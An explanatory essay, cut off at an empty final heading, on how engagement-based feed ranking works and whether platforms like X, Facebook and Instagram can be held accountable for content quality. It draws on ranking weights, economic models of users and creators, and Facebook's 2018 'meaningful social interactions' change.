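# Can social media platforms that rank by engagement be made accountable for content quality?

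## How a feed is ranked and what accountability for quality would require

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X show each user a feed, a list of posts that continues for as long as the user scrolls. Some feeds are chronological and show posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms instead use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts mainly by how likely each user is to engage with them. Engagement means any recorded action on a post, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or time spent watching. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, date the switch to engagement-based ranking to 2016 at Instagram and Twitter (now X) and to 2021 at Reddit.

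Critics object that ranking by engagement favours whatever holds attention in the moment over what people would, on reflection, call good, true or useful. Some of them want platforms to be held accountable for the difference. Judging that demand requires some knowledge of what the ranking software computes, and stricter definitions of "quality" and "accountability" than public debate usually uses.

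### From millions of posts to one screen

No platform can run its best prediction model on every post for every user, so the software narrows the pool of posts in stages. In *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced together the common design from company blogs, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation software first removes posts that break the platform's rules. A quick, rough filter then picks perhaps 500 candidates that might interest the user. A more complex model scores each candidate, and a last step reorders the top of the list.

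The numbers vary by platform. In 2023 Twitter described a system that selected about 1,500 posts from hundreds of millions, then scored them, filtered them and mixed in advertisements, all in under 1.5 seconds on average. The system ran about five billion times a day.

Candidate posts come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. Finding good posts by strangers is harder, and Meta (2023) explains how Instagram does it for its Explore page. One neural network turns data about the user into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each post. Meta trains the pair so that a user's numbers lie close to those of posts the user engages with. The software then looks up the nearest posts, which is fast because it can compute the posts' numbers in advance. Engagement therefore influences which posts become candidates before any scoring begins, and a post unlike anything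 the user has engaged with may never become one.

Next, the heavier model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X (2026) lists fifteen in its description of its "For You" feed, including liking, replying, reposting, muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. Platforms train these models on records of past behaviour. In effect, the model works out how similar users treated similar posts, as Brown (2026) writes in *Recommended Selves*, following the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Engineers judge the model by how accurately it predicts these actions.

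### The score

The software now has a set of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and the feed has room for one of two posts. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives post B a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply.

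- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20
- Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.04) = 0.45

Post B wins easily, even though if a thousand users with these same probabilities saw both posts, about 100 would like A and only 50 would like B. B wins because a reply carries more weight than a like. If the two counted the same, A would win by 0.11 to 0.09, and the order flips once a reply is worth more than about 1.7 likes. The sum also treats a reply of thanks the same as a reply of abuse, which is one reason critics expect the score to drift away from quality.

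X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the code with the help of AI, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, a ratio of ten to one. It lists copying the post's link at 40 times the weight of a like. Three years earlier, a reply had 54 times the weight of a like, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, which put a reply at 27 reposts and a like at half a repost.

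JOPR explains that each of these weights multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action on the post. People often misread the weights as exchange rates between actions that users have already taken. X's weight for a report is about −234, and a claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes. But the predicted chance of a report is usually tiny, and rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. A 0.1% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, roughly as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

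Someone at the company has to choose the weights, and data alone do not determine them. Many platforms want weights that maximise retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over months or years. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, found no consensus on how to estimate those weights. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and observational data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. Weights also become outdated. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a platform that enlarges its like button, so that more people press it and each press means less.

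### Variety, policy and quality terms

The model scores each post on its own, so ten posts about the same quarrel can fill the top of the feed. Platforms correct for this after scoring, partly for commercial reasons. A monotonous feed may win more engagement today but wear users out over time, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). On X, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, by JOPR's reading of the code. If post B had been its author's third in the batch, its score would have dropped from 0.45 to just under 0.20, slightly below post A's. X also filters out spam, gore and deleted posts after ranking.

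No large platform ranks by engagement alone, as Thorburn and colleagues state categorically. The usual remedy they describe is to add terms to the score for the probability that a post belongs to an unwanted category. Brown reproduces their simplified formula, which gives these probabilities weights of −6 for a fake account, −7 for low-quality news and −10 for clickbait. The weights are illustrative, but they show how much such terms can affect a ranking. If a classifier gave post B even a 3% chance of being clickbait, the penalty of 0.30 would cut its score to 0.15, below post A's.

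The filters that platforms have named in public include the following:

- Facebook has lowered clickbait, posts that fact-checkers rated false, and links to sites with a high "click-gap", meaning sites that get far more traffic from Facebook than their standing on the rest of the web would suggest.
- YouTube has used predicted labels for "authoritative" and for sensationalist, tabloid-style videos.
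- LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice.
- Instagram's suggested posts now get a rating for how informative they are. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, attributes this rating entirely to a large language model's assessment of the post.

A platform can also take quality into account outside the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the terms in the formula from the measures a company uses to decide whether a ranking change goes live, usually after a test of one or two weeks, and from the goals it uses to judge a team over six months or a year. A platform could leave its formula alone and still reject any change that sends more views to rule-breaking posts, which someone who inspected only the formula would miss.

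### Six meanings of quality

Filters for clickbait, falsehood and spam each assume a different idea of a good post. At least six such ideas are in use, and a post can easily satisfy some and fail others. For example, a week-old anonymous account might post a video that correctly reports that a town's drinking water failed a test for lead. The video is sharply edited and clearly captioned, but the narrator calls the councillors who kept quiet about the result "vermin".

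| Meaning of quality | The test | How the video does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are its factual statements true? | Well: the water did fail the test |
| Source reliability | Does the account have a record of getting things right? | Badly: it has no record at all |
| Civility | Does it treat people with respect? | Badly |
| Craft | Is it well made? | Well |
| Users' later judgement | Are viewers glad afterwards that they saw it? | Mixed: parents of small children are, people in other towns mostly are not |
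| Effect on society | Does its spread leave the public better off? | Hard to say: families buy filters, and contempt for the council grows |

A platform would bury this video if it filtered by source but promote it if it filtered by accuracy. A regulator could claim to be defending quality whether it fined the platform for showing the video or for hiding it.

The conflict also appears in real data. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users often answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tested ranking Twitter posts by what users said they wanted to see. This ranking reduced angry and partisan posts and hostility towards the other political side. But it may also have reinforced echo chambers, so a feed that was more civil and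 better in users' own judgement may have been worse for society by another measure.

Engagement is a poor substitute for any of the six, partly because it depends on where the platform puts a post. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, with the same ten posts rotated through different positions. Participants chose which posts they would like to read, then rated posts for relevance, trustworthiness and how well made they seemed. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would pick it by about 40%, while their ratings did not differ significantly. Choosing from a screenshot differs from clicking in a live feed, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

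### Standard, check and consequence

Accountability requires a standard the platform must meet, a way for others to check whether it does, and a consequence if it fails. Each is of little use alone. An inspector with no standard can describe a feed but can't find fault with it, and a company can quietly drop a standard that nobody outside enforces.

Meta is an example of the second problem. In *Types of Content We Demote*, it tells Facebook's users that it shows "problematic or low quality" posts to fewer people. But Meta writes the list itself and can shorten it at will. In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines at once, according to its public change log, *Content Distribution Guidelines*, including those on sites that exist mainly to carry advertisements, unoriginal news articles, sensationalist health posts and click-gap. Meta deserves some credit for keeping the log, but it gave almost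 no reasons there for the July removals, and no outsider had the standing to object.

X has gone further towards allowing a check. The earlier version of its code that it released in January 2026 lacked the weights and the training data, and outside experts were unimpressed. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the German media institute Leibniz-HBI, argued in its *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that any bias now sits inside the trained model and cannot be found by reading the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* makes a similar point, that two models trained on the same data with different code will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same code. The August release added the weights. Taiwan's TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) that Elon Musk, X's owner, had also promised in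 July to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches the published code. Such a review would be a real check on X's honesty about its software but not on content quality, because X has not committed to any level of accuracy or civility that reviewers could measure it against.

Car safety is an example of full accountability. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute comparison of five platforms' feeds, independent agencies can crash-test vehicles and count road deaths, and buyers and lawmakers can act on the results. Feeds have no agreed measures, and nobody outside the companies can collect good data on outcomes. Feed quality is also somewhat harder to judge than car safety, because everyone agrees that a fatal crash is bad, while any panel of judges would disagree about the video about the lead test. Whether anyone can measure quality well enough to enforce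 it is a separate question.

The main proposals differ in whether they supply a standard for quality, a check on whether platforms meet it, or a consequence if they don't. Bridging-based ranking, which favours posts approved by people who usually disagree, offers a standard that does not require the platform to rule on what is true. Ranking by users' stated judgements takes the standard from each user. Some versions add middleware, third-party software that ranks a platform's posts on the user's behalf, which creates a mild consequence because dissatisfied users can let someone else do the ranking. External audits supply a check but need a standard from elsewhere. Legal duties supply a consequence through fines or damages. The European Union's Digital Services Act also addresses the standard and the check, because it obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their ranking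 creates and to submit to audits. Those who defend engagement as a fair guide to quality reply that a consequence already exists, because users who dislike a feed can leave.

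## The view that engagement ranking works against quality

Users can leave a feed they dislike, but they may put up with a lot before they do. Critics of engagement-based ranking argue that a platform can make its feed steadily worse for users while the metrics it tracks keep improving, even if everyone at the company means well. They blame the objective of maximizing engagement. Two mathematical models describe how this could happen, one focused on users and the other on the people who make the posts. The best-documented real case is Facebook from 2017 to 2020.

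### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that ranks by engagement to a party host who refills whichever bowl empties fastest. When a guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, the host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the refill would probably be welcome. Like the host, the platform infers what people want from what they do, an approach known as revealed preference.

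The model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user scrolls on without thinking. If the post doesn't, the reflective self takes over and decides whether to stay, weighing the rest of the session, including the stretches that the impulsive self will control. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user actually wants.

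Four quantities describe the feed and the user:

- **Value (v)** is the average benefit of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants another.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that the user carries on regardless.

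A session has two parts. At first the reflective self is enjoying the feed. It has a 1 − q chance of being finished after each post, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user cannot stop until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs W and brings nothing. Engagement here means the number of posts viewed in a session:

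Engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

User welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app and engagement is zero.

Unwanted posts raise engagement and lower welfare. For posts of a given value, the formulas imply that a change that lengthens sessions helps the user only if the user wants more than a fraction W/v of the added posts. For example, if a post is worth twice the time it takes, the user must want more than half of the added posts.

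Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the platform can change only how moreish its posts are.

| Moreishness | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Engagement | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Engagement doubles while welfare falls from 10 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that, if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare. A more moreish feed would make the user quit "cold turkey". In this model, the threat of losing users restrains the platform only once the feed is no better for the user than having no feed.

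Now suppose the platform had improved its posts instead, so that span rose from 0.9 to 0.95 and moreishness stayed at zero. Sessions would again average 20 posts, but welfare would be 20. Because average session length is the same in both cases, a well-meaning platform makes the same mistake as a greedy one. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants only to make its users happy. Such a platform runs an experiment, sees sessions double and launches the change without knowing whether it has made its posts better or more moreish. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed for the user's benefit would face the same problem if it could learn only from behaviour, and so would an outside auditor who received only engagement logs.

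Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping posts may also be more enjoyable. If average value in the example rose from 2 towards 3 as moreishness went from 0 to 1, welfare would climb from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, at a moreishness of 0.68. Engagement would be a fair guide to welfare up to that point. A platform that kept increasing moreishness would reach sessions of nearly 30 posts and a welfare of zero.

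Engagement can be misleading even when people don't lack self-control. A viewer may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have served them better. In the model, a feed with a span of 0.95 and a value of 1.3 gets 20 views and gives the user a welfare of 6, while the original feed got 10 views and gave a welfare of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available feed, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable posts. They also show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

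The results depend on strong assumptions: that posts come from the same mix throughout a session, that the user's tastes don't change with use, and that the user correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. Dropping the last assumption would probably strengthen the critics' case, since people who underestimate how long they will scroll may keep coming back to a feed that makes them worse off.

A more serious limitation is that the model leaves open how moreish real feeds are. Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect that feeds are very moreish. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from one user to the next, so software that learns to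 predict behaviour will learn them best. The resulting feed then prompts more such reactions, which become the next round of training data. Lerman argues for this effect without measuring it, but platforms could measure moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, for example, inserting a reminder to take a break. If many users leave as soon as they see it, they were probably staying against their better judgement.

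### Creators who choose between quality and tricks

Kleinberg and colleagues let the platform choose from a given range of content. In practice, people who want an audience adapt their posts to the ranking. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between two or more creators, who each make one post and decide how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. A trick is anything that raises engagement but makes the post worse for the user, such as a clickbait headline or a gratuitous insult. In the simplest version:

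Engagement = quality + tricks

Benefit to the user = quality − (tricks / tolerance) + baseline

Cost to the creator = quality + (price of tricks × tricks)

Tolerance is how readily the user puts up with tricks. The baseline is what a post is worth if its creator makes no effort. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort, while a unit of tricks takes at least 0 but less than 1.

The creators choose at the same time, and then a user arrives. The platform excludes posts that would leave the user worse off than reading nothing, and recommends the remaining post with the highest engagement. Its creator receives 1 and the others receive nothing, although all of them have put in effort. In equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, creators vary their effort unpredictably, as bidders might in a sealed auction.

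Creators add quality only because users leave posts with too many tricks. A creator adds tricks until the user is about to leave, and then has to add quality before adding more. If tolerance and baseline are both 1, a post with three units of tricks needs two units of quality, and a post with four needs three. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and the most carefully researched article may have the most lurid headline. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance, provided that tricks take some effort or expense. When users' tolerances differ, the pattern holds among posts aimed at the same type of user but not necessarily across all posts.

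They also looked for the pattern in survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about posts in their feeds, using the post author's apparent anger as the measure of tricks and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, and because likes are themselves a form of engagement, the result might show only that angry posts attract likes.

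The model's oddest result concerns the price of tricks. Making tricks more expensive should presumably push creators towards quality, but it does the opposite. Winning is worth 1, so no creator will spend more than that. If tricks are free, a creator can spend the whole budget on quality and reach a quality of 1. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the creator has to pay for them too, and quality cannot exceed one third. With two creators, and tolerance and baseline still at 1, the averages work out as follows:

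| How the platform picks a post | Quality of the post | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, when tricks are free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, when tricks cost half as much as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues conclude from this that if platforms published what they rank by, creators would no longer have to work out how to game the ranking, so tricks would take less effort and quality would rise. That would count in favour of X's decision to publish its weights. But the table suggests that the case for publishing is much weaker. When tricks take no effort, quality rises nearly fivefold, but the user ends up slightly worse off because creators use every gain in quality to get away with more tricks. The result also depends on users being able to see how good a post is before they read it, and clickbait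 headlines work because users can't.

In the table, random selection is much better for the user than ranking by engagement. Creators who cannot improve their chances put no effort into either quality or tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection is always better for users if they all have the same tolerance and the baseline is above zero. If the baseline is zero or lower, both methods leave users with nothing. If users differ in tolerance, either method can be better. In the cases they constructed with two types of user, engagement ranking was better when the types were fairly similar and worse when they were far apart.

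Few people would want a random feed in practice. A positive baseline means that even a post made with no effort is worth reading, which is not true of spam. The comparison is more useful as a warning that a two-week experiment that reorders existing posts cannot show what creators would make if the new ranking became permanent.

Immorlica and colleagues also find that ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. This can happen when users' tolerances vary widely, because under engagement ranking each creator then aims at a narrow group and puts in little effort. They prove this for two creators whose tricks take no effort. It does not happen when users are identical. A platform also cannot observe quality directly, so it would have to rely on something like occasional user feedback.

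### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's January 2018 ranking change bears on both models. Its users had been commenting, liking and resharing less through 2017, and its own analysts never established why. The company rebuilt its News Feed around a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying people would spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a further motive in leaked company documents. Staff feared that if people kept interacting less, they would eventually stop using Facebook.

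Facebook developed the weights in little more than a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment with about five different words could count as significant, so a stranger's five-word insult could earn 9 points, as many as nine undiscounted likes.

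Facebook did try to base the weights on what people value. It surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. But Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

The change worked by the company's main measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this divergence between engagement and users' own judgement.

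Creators adapted too. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking the list or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had his own reasons to object. But Facebook's researchers checked his complaint in November 2018 and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments. Metz reports that they saw the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

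Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their tone. Still, they are first-hand descriptions of the incentive in Immorlica and colleagues' game.

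In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the leaked documents to trace how much weight Facebook's ranking gave the angry emoji. An angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, before Facebook cut its weight to zero that September. An employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff then proposed different weights for different emotions, but the company rejected this at the last minute because it was wary of judging one emotion against another.

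Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected that press coverage had played down the equal boost given to the "love" emoji, which people used about 25 times as often as "angry". Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per emoji, "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons, which partly supports the objection. But a feed ranks individual posts, so even a small share of clicks can matter a great deal if it is concentrated on the worst posts. Comments and reshares probably did more damage overall, since they could earn six times as many points as an emoji. In internal memos, researchers described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

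Facebook's penalties for bad posts were a weak defence. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook demoted some bad posts by halving their scores, which made no practical difference to posts that scored so high.

MSI, the measure that had caused the problem, also influenced which fixes Facebook would accept. Staff wanted to remove a boost for posts that its software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on posts about politics and health reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. By her account, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In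 August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Facebook disputes much of this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the company had already ranked by likes, comments and shares, and that it had run three tests before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to those who blame MSI for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the charge that the change rewarded worse posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that charge when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

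Some employees also defended ranking itself. In "Is Ranking Good?", a May 2018 presentation that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin made public in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, an employee answered "Probably" and noted that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off. The same employee worried that ranking had made friendships on the site mean less, because people could add near-strangers without seeing much of what they posted. The drop in usage does not settle whether ranking favors quality, since a feed of low-quality posts and a feed of high-quality posts would both lose views if the platform stopped choosing posts for their appeal.

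The strongest evidence that Facebook could have done better is what happened after it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and Merrill and Oremus report that their activity did not change. Part of the fault therefore lay in the particular weights, and Facebook could correct it without giving up engagement-based ranking. But engagement data alone would not have revealed the problem. Staff found it by checking which posts contained misinformation and by learning that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Even then, when choosing between a weight of 0 and one of 0.5, they asked the communications department which would be more "externally defendable". Facebook did not publish its weights, so nobody outside the company could ask it to defend them until the documents leaked.

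## The view that engagement is a fair guide and quality is not for platforms to judge

Some defenders of engagement-based ranking concede that people click on things they later regret. They argue that what people do over months or years is still better evidence of what they value than a critic's opinion of their feed, and that companies already correct for the worst failures. Others think that a bad feed does less harm than a person or government with the power to enforce a good one. Companies often make both arguments, although in court the first can undermine the second.

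### Users keep coming back

A click shows only that something caught a person's eye, but someone who opens the same app every day for three years has decided to do so about a thousand times. In an interview for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, a co-author of Cunningham and colleagues' workshop paper, argued that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. In the two-selves model, too, the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

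Ranking also helps people see posts they would otherwise miss. Before Instagram introduced it, people missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections, according to *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023).

The best evidence that ranking brings people back comes from the workshop, where 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute spent a day arguing over 20 propositions. Several platforms had run long experiments that put some users on a mostly chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to return, and the gap lasted for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues add the following public figures:

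| Platform | Length of test | Effect of a mostly chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2018 document) | 10 days | 3% less time spent, and still falling |
| Facebook (2020) | 3 months | 20% less time spent |
| Instagram (2020) | 3 months | 10% less time spent |
| Twitter (from 2016) | Several years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

Loyalty to friends on the platform cannot explain these gaps, since people in both groups had friends there. But the figures in the table measure time and views, while the argument is about retention, for which Cunningham and colleagues relied largely on what platform staff told them. The ranked feeds also used many terms besides predicted engagement, so the gaps cannot be attributed to engagement alone. A chronological feed is also a weak comparison, because users who prefer a ranked feed to it might prefer some third kind to both. In the two-selves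 model, people keep returning as long as the feed is even slightly better than no feed.

Surveys of Facebook users give conflicting evidence about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking. When Facebook tested the ranking against a group without it, the ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people, with a six-month comparison group, found no difference in general well-being. Both results are hard to reconcile with the 2018 surveys in which many users thought their feeds had got worse. The experiments are better evidence about the ranking change, because opinion of Facebook could have fallen that year for other reasons. But a 0.5% increase is weak evidence that users welcomed the change.

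Defenders can also point out that few people turn ranking off. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users did. But most people never change a setting, and the default evidently had a large effect when Meta let people hide like counts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to switch the option on themselves, while 35% left them hidden when Meta had switched it on for them.

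### Where quality pays and where it doesn't

Many workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be lower quality, especially posts about politics and health. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users rated the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world" more often than average.

Such correlations can mislead, because a post that scores badly on both engagement and quality rarely reaches a feed. Among the posts that do, those weak on one measure will tend to be strong on the other, even if the two are unrelated across all posts. Participants knew about this problem and still thought the negative relationship was often real.

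If it is real, a platform that ranks by engagement alone may lose users in the long run. Two experiments suggest as much:

- Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

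Surveys about individual posts may help too. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them in their models, and several said at least one such model predicted long-term retention. Other survey models did not predict it. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers at only about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether surveys improve retention.

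A defender can use these findings to argue that if better posts bring users back, a profit-seeking company will supply them without any regulator. But the benefit may arrive long after the company makes its decision. Launch tests usually last a week or two, and in Facebook's experiment the worse feed was still ahead after a month. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will bring benefits in two years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement, which gives staff a personal reason not to wait.

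Some kinds of quality may never be profitable for platforms. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and scams, from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech. Both attract clicks, but low-quality posts tend to drive users away, while sensitive posts tend to bring them back. Platforms have asked people what they think of sensitive posts, and the answers have often been more favourable than the companies hoped.

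The argument from user demand is therefore much stronger for some meanings of quality than for others. A company that wants to keep its users has its own reasons to get rid of clickbait, but not contempt for the other political party if its users enjoy it. A critic who objects to that contempt has to appeal to civility or the effect on society, and must be willing to overrule what many users say they want.

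### Companies already weigh other goals

People who have worked on these systems often say that the public has too simple a picture of them. Arcamona and colleagues, three of whom worked at Meta, write that Instagram aims for "user value" rather than the most possible time on the app. Staff assess this value from surveys, research and expert advice as well as from activity. In surveys, for example, users often say that clickbait is not worth their time, even though they engage with it. Instagram also does not recommend certain sensationalist or misleading posts, however much engagement they attract.

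Cunningham, a data scientist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, similarly says that company leaders care most about long-run retention, although individual teams often have engagement targets. He says leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention.

These other goals do seem to affect what people see. Twitter users on the long-running chronological feed saw fewer posts overall, but the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher, which suggests that the ranked feed was filtering out some abuse. Facebook was also not the only platform to treat political posts differently, as two more at the workshop said they had modified their ranking for political and health content.

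Meta's employees have an obvious interest in this account, and Meta gives money to Lawfare, which published it, though Lawfare says it handled the article independently. Iyer, who has left the company, says the dominant terms in ranking "are still engagement" and that companies have added some quality signals.

Both descriptions can be accurate. A list of goals does not show how much a company will give up for each, and outsiders rarely learn what happens when two goals conflict. One public case, Facebook's dispute over reshares, suggests that a drop in MSI was almost enough on its own to block a change. The defence is an answer to the charge that companies care only about clicks, but it gives outsiders no way to check how much companies care about anything else.

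### Few people may see the worst content

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argued that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out. If that is right, critics who blame ranking may have cause and effect reversed, and changing everyone's feed would inconvenience many users because of what a small group seeks out.

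The argument covers falsehood and inflammatory posts better than it covers other kinds of low-quality content, which can reach well beyond a fringe audience. In 2021 and 2022, Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. The Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, found that between 60% and 80% of the posts failed a basic check because the account was anonymous, the material was copied, spam networks had spread it, or it broke Facebook's own rules.

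A small share of a huge audience can also be a lot of people, since 1% of two billion users is 20 million. A large effect on such a group can look small in an average. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Their example is diet videos, which are harmless to most viewers but could do serious damage to someone with an eating disorder.

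It is also hard to tell how much of what people on the fringe watch is their own choice. When someone chooses to watch one conspiracy video, the model may recommend ten more. After a year of such recommendations, that person's viewing history will show a strong interest in conspiracy videos, but not how much of that interest existed before the recommendations began.

If a few people see most of the worst content, that may be a reason to write a narrower standard. Researchers at YouTube have described a change to its recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the most exposed 5% of users, whereas most changes target the average. Budak and colleagues themselves want to hold platforms accountable for what the most heavily exposed people see.

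### Who would set the standard

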